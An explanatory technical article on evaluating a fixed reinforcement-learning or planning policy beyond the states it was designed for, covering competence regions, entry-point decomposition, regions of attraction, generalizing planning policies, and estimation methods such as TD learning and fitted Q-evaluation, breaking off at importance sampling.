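# Evaluating a policy beyond the states it was designed for

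## What does it mean to evaluate a policy outside the states it was designed for?

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, policy evaluation means working out how well a fixed rule of behaviour, called a *policy*, performs from each situation in which it might start. Engineers usually build or train a policy for a limited set of situations, and eventually someone wants to use it in others, such as a second warehouse for a warehouse robot or a bigger map for a route planner. They can retrain the policy, or they can leave it unchanged and find out from which of the new situations it still works. The second option requires evaluating the policy over a larger set of states than it was designed for.

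### The value of a fixed policy

A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charging dock illustrates the parts of the problem. Its *state* is its position in the hallway, which we can divide into cells numbered by distance from the dock. Its *actions* are to drive forward, drive back or wait. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. Transitions have probabilities because the wheels can slip. In this example, driving towards the dock works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. This robot's policy is to drive towards the dock from every cell.

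The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor together form a *Markov decision process* if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

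The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards when policy $\pi$ gives every action. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For the vacuum cleaner with $\gamma = 0.9$, the cell next to the dock has $V(1) = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times V(1)$, which gives 0.989. The next two cells away from the dock have values of 0.880 and 0.784.

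With a finite number of states, this is a system of linear equations, one for each state. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of expected rewards under the policy and $\mathbf{T}$ is its matrix of transition probabilities, the solution is $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma\mathbf{T})^{-1}\mathbf{r}$. In practice people seldom know $\mathbf{T}$, so they have to estimate the values from runs, sometimes those of a different policy (off-policy evaluation).

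Policy *optimisation*, unlike evaluation, replaces the average over the policy's own actions with a maximum over all available actions, and its solution is the value of the best possible behaviour. As Murphy notes, a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has up to $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies to choose among, whereas evaluation takes a single policy as given. A low value under evaluation therefore means that the given policy does badly from that state, though another policy might do well from there.

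### Design region, larger space, competence region

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's makers built and tested their rule for cells 1 to 3 only. Those cells are the *design region*. The real hallway goes on. Cell 4 has a shaggy rug, on which the robot gets through to cell 3 half the time and jams its brush for good the other half. Cell 5 is bare floor again, and cell 6 lies below a step that the robot cannot climb. All six cells make up the *larger state space*. The Bellman equation extends to it without any change in form:

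| Cell | What lies there | Value ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Probability of docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare floor | 0.989 | 1 |
| 2 | bare floor | 0.880 | 1 |
| 3 | bare floor | 0.784 | 1 |
| 4 | rug | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| 5 | bare floor | 0.314 | 0.5 |
| 6 | below a step | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ because a discounted value mixes the chance of success with the time it takes. Cells 4 and 5, for example, have the same chance of success but different values. Setting $\gamma = 1$, giving a reward of 1 on success and ending every failed run with 0 makes the value equal to the probability of success. (If the policy can circle forever, the equation then has several solutions, and the true probability is the smallest non-negative one.) A *success predictor* estimates this probability for each state. Saying where the policy works also requires a threshold, and the *competence region* is the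 set of states whose true probability of success reaches it. At a threshold of 0.9 the region is cells 1 to 3, and at 0.5 it is cells 1 to 5.

The competence region need not contain the whole design region. If a slip in cell 3 instead carried the robot back onto the rug, the probability $p$ of docking from cell 3 would satisfy $p = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5p$, which gives $p \approx 0.947$. At a threshold of 0.95, cell 3 would fail the test even though it is inside the design region. The value of a state depends on every state the policy can reach from it, so an evaluation confined to the design region is complete only if the policy never leaves that region.

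### How a state space can be larger

The extra cells in the hallway add states that are described in the same way as the original ones, but with some new values.

A state space also grows when each state gets more variables. If a dog is added to the house, each state includes the dog's position as well as the robot's cell, and the old policy has no input for the dog's position. If the dog can lie in any of the six cells or be out of the hallway, six states become 42. Each new variable multiplies the number of states in this way, so such spaces soon become too large to list.

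The problem itself can also get bigger. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks, a policy trained on small puzzles may face one with fifty blocks. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, measure the size of an instance by its number of objects and train on small instances in order to solve large ones. The larger state space here is the set of all states of all instances, because the fifty-block puzzle has its own states rather than adding new ones to a smaller puzzle. Murphy similarly distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, such as the randomly generated levels of a video game. Real cases often combine several kinds of change. For example, a new house may have a dog as well as more cells and a different layout.

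### What the question needs before it has an answer

None of this can start until the policy can run at all in the new states. That takes a map $\varphi$ from each new state to an input the policy accepts, and a map $\psi$ from the policy's outputs to actions that exist in the new setting. The behaviour under evaluation is then the composite

$$\pi'(s) = \psi\big(\pi(\varphi(s))\big)$$

The state map $\varphi$ may be trivial for extra hallway cells if the policy is a rule such as "drive towards the dock". A lookup table with three rows has no entry for cell 5, so somebody has to decide which row to use. With the dog, the obvious $\varphi$ drops the dog from the description, but $\varphi$ could also report the dog as a wall. These choices produce different behaviour from the same policy, and therefore different value functions, so an evaluation always applies to the policy together with its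 maps. *LISPR* (Graves, Jin and Luo, 2020), a framework for reusing old policies, requires both maps to exist for transfer, but it defines the state map from the old space to the new one, while the policy's input has to be mapped from the new space to the old.

When a map drops a variable, the policy cannot respond to that variable, but the evaluation should still include it. The robot never docks when the dog is asleep across cell 1 and always docks when the dog is elsewhere. If the evaluator records only the robot's cell, and the dog happened to lie across cell 1 in 30% of the test runs, the estimate for cell 2 will be 0.7. That estimate is wrong for both situations and will change if the dog lies there more or less often.

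The new states also need a definition of success and failure, and the old one may not carry over. For example, a rule that counted "reached the dock" as success in an empty hallway doesn't cover running over the dog's tail. The definition also includes a time limit. Gros and colleagues allow a run $3N + n$ steps, where $N$ is the average length of a reference planner's solutions on the largest training instances and $n$ is the number of objects. A later paper with the same main title, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), allows $100 + n$. Under either rule, a policy that would eventually reach the goal fails if it takes too long. Some runs will succeed under one limit and fail under the other, so a competence region depends on the time limit as much as on the threshold.

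### Planning on part of the space

Planning researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s because their state spaces were too large to solve in full. They solved a part and had to decide what to assume about the rest. *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) describes a planner of this sort for a mobile robot. A journal version, *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, appeared in 1995.

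The planner computes a policy on an *envelope* $E$, a subset of the states, plus one artificial state named *out* that stands for everywhere else. The probability of falling out is whatever the envelope leaves over:

$$\Pr(s,a,\textit{out}) = 1 - \sum_{s' \in E}\Pr(s,a,s')$$

In the model, the robot cannot leave *out*, and the designer sets the value of *out*, for instance as the estimated value of the state the robot entered minus a penalty for replanning time. The planner starts with a likely path from the start to the goal and finds the best policy for the states on it. It then simulates that policy to see which outside states the robot enters most often, adds them to the envelope, and solves again, repeating until the deadline. Outside the envelope, a set of default "reflexes" supplies the actions. These are an early example of a *fallback*, meaning whatever acts when the policy does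 not.

Dean and colleagues tried this on a floor plan with 166 locations and four headings, or 664 states, where each step before the goal cost 1. One location was a stairwell the robot could never leave. While the stairwell lay outside the envelope, the best policy took the shortest path past it. Once the envelope included the stairwell, the policy skirted it, and after a further extension it took a longer and safer route. The policy changed because *out*, which stood for every state outside the envelope, had a value of −4,000, while a cost of 1 per step forever, at the run's discount factor of 0.999999, adds up to −1,000,000. The value of *out* had therefore understated the cost of entering the stairwell by a factor of 250. Evaluation over the larger space replaces that single value with a separate one for each outside state.

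Dean and colleagues hoped that enlarging the envelope would improve the policy on average, though it does not guarantee a better policy at every step. They thought this hope was reasonable for most navigation problems, except mazes. Gardiol and Kaelbling (2003), in *Envelope-based Planning in Relational MDPs*, later applied the envelope to problems described by objects and the relations between them.

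*Region-Based Approximations for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (Zhang and Liu, 2013; first published in 1997) solves a planning problem for a restricted set of states, then uses a formula to extend the solution to the whole space. The problem involves a robot whose location is uncertain because its sensors are noisy. The robot keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each possible location, and the policy has to give an action for every such belief. To make the problem tractable, Zhang and Liu imagine an oracle that, after each step, names a small region containing the true location. The robot's belief then always stays within one of the regions, so the planner only has to solve for beliefs of that kind.

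The real robot has no oracle, and its beliefs spread wider. Zhang and Liu therefore took the formula that picks the best action for a confined belief and applied it to any belief. The formula uses one-step lookahead and computes the value of what follows as if the oracle would help. The policy therefore relies on an optimistic assumption outside the restricted set. Whether this does any harm depends on the building and the sensors.

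Zhang and Liu tested the extended policy in simulation. Extra information cannot make the best achievable result worse, so the oracle-aided problem gives an upper bound on what any policy could achieve without the oracle. The gap between simulated runs with and without the oracle limits how far the extended policy can be from the best. In two simulated offices of 280 and 200 states, with 1,000 trials for each setting, the gap was small when driving forward worked 88% of the time and the sensors recognised a wall 90% of the time. With both figures at 70%, the policy built from the smallest regions, which were single locations, did very badly. Somewhat larger regions fixed this in one office but not in the other, where the robot quickly got close to the goal but could not tell the goal room from similar rooms nearby. Zhang and Liu could see from the trials where the policy failed as well as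 how often, but only for runs in which the robot knew its starting position.

### Average scores and unfamiliar states

Most reports of how well a policy does outside its design region give only its average score over a test set, which depends on the mix of instances in that set. A policy that solves every instance with up to 20 objects but no larger ones would score 90% on a test set where nine in ten instances are that small, and 10% where only one in ten is.

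Gros and colleagues found this problem in the fixed test sets of the 2023 International Planning Competition, where the gaps between instance sizes are so large that the share of solved instances at each size is mostly 0% or 100%. They instead generate random instances at every size and run the policy until their estimate of its success rate is precise enough, then move up a size, stopping once the rate repeatedly falls below a threshold. In Transport, a delivery-planning problem, they tested three policies from the same training run that differed only in how the final policy was picked. These stayed above the threshold up to sizes 23, 37 and 67. The success rates still average over all instances of one size, whereas a success predictor must separate hard states from easy ones within a size.

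The other common substitute is a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, usually called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a classifier can be right on unfamiliar inputs, which a good novelty detector rejects, and wrong on familiar ones, which it accepts. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes defining the term by the model's performance on the input. In *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), failure detection aims to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, whether or not the inputs have shifted.

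The mismatch between novelty and failure is probably worse for policies, because failure can come long after the state that led to it. A patterned carpet in cell 2 makes the camera images new, but the wheels may grip as well as before. Cell 5 looks like any other bare floor, so it should not trigger a novelty detector, but half the runs that start there end on the rug in the next cell.

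## Why can a policy work beyond its design region, and where does it stop working?

A policy can succeed from a state its designers never considered if its actions lead to states they did consider. For example, a robot that starts in a new cell at the far end of the hallway and drives towards its dock soon reaches a cell the policy was designed for, and from there the policy works as intended. The policy fails if something stops the robot on the way, or if the robot reaches a cell from which the policy was already unreliable.

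### Splitting up the chance of success

Let $D$ be the design region and $p(s)$ the probability that the policy completes its task from state $s$. Every successful run from a state outside $D$ either enters $D$ before it succeeds or never enters it. Let $h(s,e)$ be the probability that a run from $s$ enters $D$ and that $e$ is the first state it reaches there. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the run succeeds without entering $D$ at all. Then

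$$p(s) = \sum_{e \in D} h(s,e)\,p(e) + q(s)$$

The *entry points* are the states $e$ at which runs arrive. The formula holds because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a run that has arrived at $e$ has the same chance of success as a run that started there. A time limit breaks this unless the state includes the time left, because a run that used most of its steps before reaching $e$ has a worse chance than one that starts there.

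The sum equals the chance of entering $D$ times the average success rate from the entry points, weighted by how often runs arrive at each one. This average can differ greatly from the average over the whole design region. Suppose $D$ has four states, and the policy always succeeds from three of them and 60% of the time from the fourth. Its average over $D$ is 90%. But if all runs from outside enter through the fourth state, and none can succeed without entering, no outside state has a success rate above 60%.

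### A corridor with one bad step

A corridor has ten cells, numbered from the goal, which lies just beyond cell 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy is "step left", towards the goal, and its designers designed it only for cells 1 to 4. Cell 7 has a bad floor, so stepping left from it leads to cell 6 half the time and ends the run in failure the other half. A detour through two side cells, d1 and then d2, also leads from cell 7 to cell 6. The policy moves from d1 to d2 and from d2 to cell 6, but from cell 7 it crosses the bad floor instead of entering d1.

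| Cell | Chance of reaching cells 1–4 | Probability of success | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | already there | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | already there | 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | already there | 1 | 0.810 |
| 4 | already there | 1 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.590 |
| d2 | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| d1 | 1 | 1 | 0.478 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.239 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.215 |
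| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.194 |

A run that starts outside the design region can reach the goal only through cell 4, and the policy always succeeds from there. The probability of success from an outside cell is therefore the probability of reaching cell 4. That probability is 1 from cells 5, 6, d1 and d2. It is 0.5 from cell 7 and every cell behind it, because runs from all those cells have to cross the same bad floor. At a threshold of 0.9, the competence region has eight cells, compared with four in the design region.

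The last term of the formula matters when the walker can succeed without entering the design region. If a side door in cell 9 takes the walker straight to the goal one time in five, the success rate from cell 9 is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 = 0.6$. An evaluator who counted only successes from runs that entered the design region would get 0.4.

So far, evaluation has changed what we know about the policy but not the policy itself. It still steps left from cell 7, and half of those runs still fail. Going around through d1 and d2 would be safer, but that would require a different policy.

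### Confusing distance with failure

As in the hallway, the discounted values in the table mix the chance of success with the time it takes. When the only reward is 1 on arrival, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = p(s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T-1} \mid \text{success}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal. Cell 6, six steps away, has a value of $0.9^5 = 0.590$, and cell 7 has a value of $0.5 \times 0.9^6 = 0.266$.

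Suppose an engineer trusts the policy wherever its discounted value is at least 0.7. This rule accepts cells 1 to 4 and wrongly rejects cells 5 and 6 and the two side cells. The accepted cells happen to be exactly the design region, so the engineer might conclude that the policy works nowhere else.

A cut at 0.3 would give the right answer in this corridor only because the corridor is short. A perfectly safe cell 14 steps from the goal would have a value of $0.9^{13} = 0.254$, which is lower than the value of cell 7, so no cut could accept the safe cell and reject the risky one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same problem arises for safe cells more than 75 steps away. A success predictor avoids it by estimating $p(s)$ directly.

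### Failing inside the design region, or drifting out of it

As with the slip in the hallway's cell 3, a policy can fall short inside its design region, and a flaw at an entry point also lowers the success rate outside it. Suppose that stepping left from cell 4 throws the walker back to cell 7 one time in five. Half of the walkers thrown back get across the bad floor and return to cell 4, so

$$p(4) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times p(4)$$

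which gives $p(4) \approx 0.889$. At a threshold of 0.9, cell 4 is now outside the competence region. So are cells 5, 6, d1 and d2, because every run from them passes through cell 4. The region shrinks from eight cells to three because of one unreliable step in a cell that the designers thought they had covered.

Tests that stop at the border of the design region would give the wrong estimate for cell 4. The estimate is 0.8 if the tester counts every run that leaves the region as a failure, and 1 if the tester discards those runs.

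### Regions of attraction

Control engineers call the set of states from which a controller works its *region of attraction*. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of all starting states from which the controlled system converges to the desired resting state. In a system without randomness, each starting state either always leads to the resting state or never does, so the success threshold doesn't affect which states are in the region.

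A standard example is a pendulum that a motor at its pivot has to balance upright. Gravity pulls it over with a torque of $mgl\sin\theta$, where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ the angle from upright. The sine makes the equations hard to solve, so the designer replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is accurate only for small angles. The simplified problem has a known best solution, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It minimises a cost that grows with the square of the deviation from upright and the square of the motor's effort. The resulting controller applies a torque of

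$$u = -K_0\theta - K_1\dot\theta$$

where $\dot\theta$ is the speed of rotation and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are fixed numbers. Its design region is the set of states near upright where the simplification is accurate.

Gross, Maywald and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, mapped where such a controller works by running 100,000 simulations for each version of the pendulum, starting from random angles and from speeds of up to 10 radians per second in either direction. Without a torque limit, the controller seemed to bring the pendulum upright from everywhere. One reason is probably that the simplification errs in a helpful direction. It replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is larger in size away from upright, so gravity is weaker than the controller's design assumes. The error also shrinks as the pendulum rises into the design region.

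A torque limit restricts the states from which a controller can bring a pendulum upright. Gravity's torque on the pendulum that Gross and colleagues built peaks at 2.98 newton metres, when the arm is horizontal, and they limited the motor to half of that. Gravity's torque equals the motor's limit at 30 degrees from upright, so a pendulum at rest at 45 degrees falls whatever torque the controller calls for. A pendulum that is already swinging upwards can still reach upright. In one experiment, a different controller swung the pendulum up from the bottom, and the LQR took over at about 75 degrees, with the pendulum rising at 4.4 radians per second. At that angle, the simplified model overstates gravity's torque by 35%. The LQR still brought the pendulum almost upright, and Gross and colleagues attribute the small remaining error to friction.

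Gross and colleagues also propose a formula for the region. The predicted torque must stay within the motor's limit, both at the start and later in the run. The gap between the simplified and the true gravity torque must not exceed that limit either, so that the motor can make up for the model's error. For their physical pendulum, the gravity condition allows angles up to about 86 degrees. When they left this condition out for a longer and lighter simulated pendulum, the formula accepted many states from which the pendulum did not recover. With the condition included, they found no accepted state that failed, in simulation or in 570 runs on the real device.

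Simulations like these need a criterion for when a run has converged. Gross and colleagues count a run as a success if the pendulum is very close to upright after ten seconds, but this does not guarantee that it will stay there. For a robot that balances on two wheels, Fici and colleagues first prove that an LQR converges from every state in a small set around upright. They then simulate runs from random states further out and count a run as a success if it enters the small set without exceeding the motor's voltage limit.

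This is the entry-point formula with only the chance of entering the set left to estimate. The success rate is 1 at every entry point, and $q(s) = 0$ because the set surrounds upright, so no run can converge to upright without entering it.

Fici and colleagues use the same small set for two other controllers, after checking that inside the set both give the same motor commands as the LQR. They needed this check because the proof applies only to the LQR.

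For a pole hinged on a moving cart, *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) also proves that a swing-up controller brings the pole, in finite time, into a region from which an LQR provably balances it.

### A policy trained from a single starting point

The physics of a task can also determine the shape of a learned policy's competence region. In *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning*, Vona and Lauga (2021) trained a policy to hold a small drop at the centre of a simulated fluid. Four rotating cylinders, one at each corner of a square, create a flow that carries the drop towards the centre vertically and away from it horizontally. Without control, any displacement to the left or right keeps growing. At each step, the policy can change the speed of one cylinder by up to 70% of its normal speed. A run ends if the drop leaves a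 small square around the centre.

All the training runs started from the same point, up and to the left of the centre. After 500 runs, Vona and Lauga stopped the training and tested the policy from 625 starting points on a grid that covered the whole square. The policy succeeded from 61.12% of them. The failures clustered at the left and right edges, where the flow points away from the centre. Every run that started in the central 60% of the square's width succeeded. That strip contains 375 of the starting points, so the policy succeeded from only 7 of the other 250.

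Distance from the training start is a poor predictor of where the policy succeeds. The policy succeeds at the far corner of the strip, 0.092 units from the training start (a unit is half the distance between neighbouring cylinders), but fails from most of the left edge, which is only 0.02 units away. The strip probably reaches the top and bottom of the square because the flow carries the drop towards the horizontal axis, so the policy only has to overcome the outward flow along that axis.

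Vona and Lauga repeated the test with random jolts like those that molecules give a very small drop. In the strip, the success rate fell from 100% to 97.07%, or 364 of 375 starts. Outside the strip, the number of successes rose from 7 to 17. The jolts therefore blurred the edge of the competence region without moving it much.

This test cannot show whether another policy would have done better at the edges. Vona and Lauga point out that a drop further from the centre generally needs larger changes in cylinder speed, so no policy with the same 70% limit may be able to succeed from some of the failed starts. Starts at the edge are also at a disadvantage because a run ends when the drop leaves the square, which gives the drop no room to drift before recovering. Vona and Lauga successfully trained separate policies from six different points, but all six lie within the strip.

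### Planning policies on larger puzzles

A run on a fifty-block puzzle can reach states that give the policy the same input as states from training. It never literally enters the design region, because a fifty-block puzzle never becomes a ten-block one.

Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn policies that make this easy to see. Their policies are short lists of rules about features of the state. To clear everything off a block A, for example, two rules are enough:

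- If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, pick one of them up.
- If the gripper is holding a block, put it down somewhere that is not above A.

These rules depend only on whether the gripper is full and whether any blocks remain above A. A tower of thirty blocks gives the policy the same input as a tower of nine, and each removal brings the number of blocks above A closer to zero.

Bonet and Geffner state exactly what such a policy needs to solve a puzzle. It must have a move for every unsolved state it reaches from which the goal is still possible. It must never reach a dead end, a state from which the goal is impossible, and it must never go on forever. Their method guarantees the last condition for puzzles of any size, because it accepts only sets of rules whose form prevents endless runs. It checks the other two conditions only on the training puzzles, so on a larger puzzle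 the policy can still reach a dead end or a state where no rule gives it a move.

For one version of Blocksworld, Bonet and Geffner trained a policy on five puzzles with 10 blocks each and tested it on 30 puzzles with 20 to 45 blocks. It solved all of them with help from a fallback search. In some states no single move satisfied the policy's rules, so the search had to look several moves ahead for a state that did. The 100% success rate therefore measures the policy and the search together.

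They report tests of this kind for 14 types of problem. In ten of them, the policies solved every large instance without any such search. The worst result was in Childsnack, a problem about making and serving sandwiches to children, where only 50 of 120 instances (41.7%) were solved even with the search.

These tests are weaker evidence about dead ends. Bonet and Geffner found policies for 20 of the 34 types of problem they tried, but the larger tests did not include six of those policies, among them all four for which dead ends had appeared during training.

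Policies that use neural networks usually come without such a guarantee, and their success tends to decline gradually as the puzzles grow. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2025) measured this decline by testing policies on increasingly large instances until the success rate was below 30% for two sizes in a row. The best Blocksworld policy trained on 7 to 14 objects stayed above that level up to 59 objects. In Logistics, a policy trained on 8 to 15 objects did so only up to 29.

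A simple model shows why a decline might be gradual. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, 61% of runs survive 50 steps and 30% survive 120. The corridor would behave this way if every cell had a slightly bad floor instead of one cell having a very bad one. Real mistakes are often recoverable and may cluster in particular states, so this model gives only a rough idea of the decline's shape.

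The 2026 *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* applies the same protocol with a maximum size of 100 and includes clear cases of policies failing inside their design region. Its networks learn from optimal plans to predict the total cost of reaching the goal starting with each available action, and the policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The table shows the size at which the evaluation ended, either because success fell below 30% or because the size reached the maximum.

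| Problem | Objects in training | Plain training | Training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 5 | 55 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 62 |
| Childsnack | 8–38 | 16 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 46 | 100 |

With plain training, the evaluation in the first three problems ended at sizes that the training set had covered, and in Floortile the policy solved nothing. The networks had still fitted their training data well, since their predictions for the actions in the optimal plans were off by only 0.54 on average across ten types of problem. But the plans contained no examples of bad actions, and the networks predicted nearly the same cost for those as for good ones, so the policy often chose more or less at random. The training set had covered the right states but only some of the actions available in them. The penalty fixes this by raising the predicted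 costs of actions that the plans did not use.

In these experiments the policy is not allowed to revisit a state, which prevents it from going in circles. The results therefore apply to the policy with this rule, and the same network might do worse without it.

The protocol's threshold is a 30% success rate, so the size a policy reaches can be far beyond the size at which it stops being reliable. With the penalty, the Rovers and Transport policies both reached the maximum size of 100, but their success rates summed over all sizes were 64.4 and 92.7, respectively. The Transport policy solved nearly every instance, but the Rovers policy failed on many, and its limit would be well below 100 at a threshold of 90%.

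## How is a policy evaluated from experience?

We could calculate the corridor's success rates because we knew the chance of crossing the bad floor. For a real robot, we have to estimate such chances from runs, and the available runs may come from a different policy than the one we want to evaluate. The methods for doing this differ in the data they require and the errors they produce.

### Sweeping through known transitions

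If we know every transition probability, we can solve the Bellman equation exactly, but doing so directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. The usual shortcut starts with an estimate of 0 for every state, then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the previous sweep's estimates.

In the corridor, a cell's estimated success probability after $k$ sweeps is the chance of reaching the goal from that cell within $k$ steps. After six sweeps, cells 1 to 6 are at 1 and cell 7 is still at 0. Cell 7 reaches 0.5 on the seventh sweep, and cell 10 does so on the tenth. Because the estimates start at 0 and never fall, they approach the smallest non-negative solution, which is the true one. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error to 1% of its original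 size therefore takes at most 44 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities. Suppose a policy survives each step with probability 0.98, but the model uses 0.99. The calculated chance of surviving 50 steps is then 61%, while the true chance is 36%.

### Averaging rollouts

A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a chosen state. The simplest way to estimate the success rate from that state is to run $n$ rollouts and compute the fraction that succeed. This method needs no transition probabilities, and it works even if the state description leaves out something important, as long as the test conditions match the conditions in which the policy will be used.

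The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true success rate. With $p = 0.5$ and 100 rollouts, that is five percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. (Turning such an error into a guarantee takes more work.)

The main drawback is that someone has to put the system into each starting state many times, which is easy in a simulator but often hard or dangerous with a physical robot. At 100 rollouts each, the 625 starting points that Vona and Lauga used for their drop would take 62,500 runs. But each rollout also provides an outcome for every state it passes through, so a run from cell 10 that fails on the bad floor counts as a failure for cells 10, 9, 8 and 7.

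### Temporal-difference learning

Averaging ignores that one state leads to another. Suppose 100 runs start in cell 7 and 52 of them succeed, while a single run starts in cell 8 and fails on the bad floor. The average for cell 8 is 0. But the policy always goes from cell 8 to cell 7, and 52 of the 101 attempts to cross from cell 7 succeeded, so 0.515 is a much better estimate for both cells.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes use of this link. As Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to Off-policy TD Learning*, explain, its main idea is to treat the change from one prediction to the next as an error in the earlier prediction. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the update is

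$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$, $V(7) = 0.5$ and $V(8) = 0$, a step from cell 8 to cell 7 raises $V(8)$ to 0.05. The update happens before anyone knows how the run ends, because the estimate for the next state stands in for the outcome. This is *bootstrapping*.

If we apply TD learning repeatedly to the same batch of runs, its estimate of the value of cell 8 converges to 0.515. In general, it converges to the values we would get by estimating the transition probabilities from the data and solving the Bellman equation exactly.

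Bootstrapping also spreads mistakes. If the estimate for cell 7 is wrong, the estimates for cells 8, 9 and 10 will be wrong too. TD learning depends more on the state description than averaging does. If the description omits a dog that blocks the hallway, TD learning can credit a blocked run with rewards from runs in which the dog was elsewhere.

TD learning converges to the true values of a fixed policy if each state has its own estimate, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the policy's runs keep visiting every state. Large state spaces need a function with fewer adjustable numbers than states, such as a neural network, so changing the estimate for one state also changes others. TD learning can then diverge on data from a different policy. Suppose the estimates for states A and B are $w$ and $2w$, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. If the data contain only steps from A to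 B, each update multiplies $w$ by $1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 1.08, so $w$ grows from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates.

This happens because raising the estimate for A also raises the estimate for B, which sets the target for the next update. If the data included what happens after B, updates from those steps would bring $w$ back down. Mahmood (2017) lists instability and high variance as drawbacks of TD learning from another policy's data. Sutton and colleagues address the instability by weighting some updates more than others. They show that this makes the expected update stable when the estimates are linear in the adjustable numbers, a condition most neural networks don't meet.

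### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates values from a fixed set of recorded steps, whichever policy produced them. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced it to check whether newly learned policies respected limits, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane, using only data from older policies.

FQE estimates $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward if the first action is $a$ and policy $\pi$ chooses every action after that. Each recorded step $i$ consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a next state $s_i'$. For a policy that picks one action per state, the loop is:

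1. Start with any function $Q_0$.
2. In round $k$, compute a target for every recorded step, $y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s_i', \pi(s_i')\big)$, or just $y_i = r_i$ if the run ended there.
3. Find the function $Q_k$ that minimises the average of $\big(Q_k(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2$ over all recorded steps. This is ordinary regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds, then take $\hat V(s) = Q_K\big(s, \pi(s)\big)$.

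FQE takes the first action from the data and the next one from the policy being evaluated. Suppose the recorded walker crossed the bad floor from cell 7 half the time and took the detour half the time, succeeding in 75% of its runs from there. FQE learns a value of 0.5 for crossing and 1 for the detour. It estimates 0.5 for cell 7 because the policy "step left" always crosses. Fitted Q-iteration, the optimisation method that Le and colleagues adapted, would give 1 because it uses the best available action in the target.

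Each round's regression errors carry over into the next round's targets. If $Q_0$ is zero everywhere, $K$ rounds cover only the first $K$ steps, so stopping early underestimates success from distant states. The more serious weakness is that step 2 needs a value for the policy's action in $s_i'$. If the data rarely or never include that action in that state, the regression has to extrapolate, and no step in the loop corrects the resulting errors.

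In experiments by Le and colleagues, FQE was more accurate than other popular methods, particularly in the driving task, which has a large state space.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling doesn't estimate a value for each state. It takes whole runs of a recorded policy $\pi_b$ and gives more weight to those that the evaluated policy $\pi$ would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run with $H$ steps is

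$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

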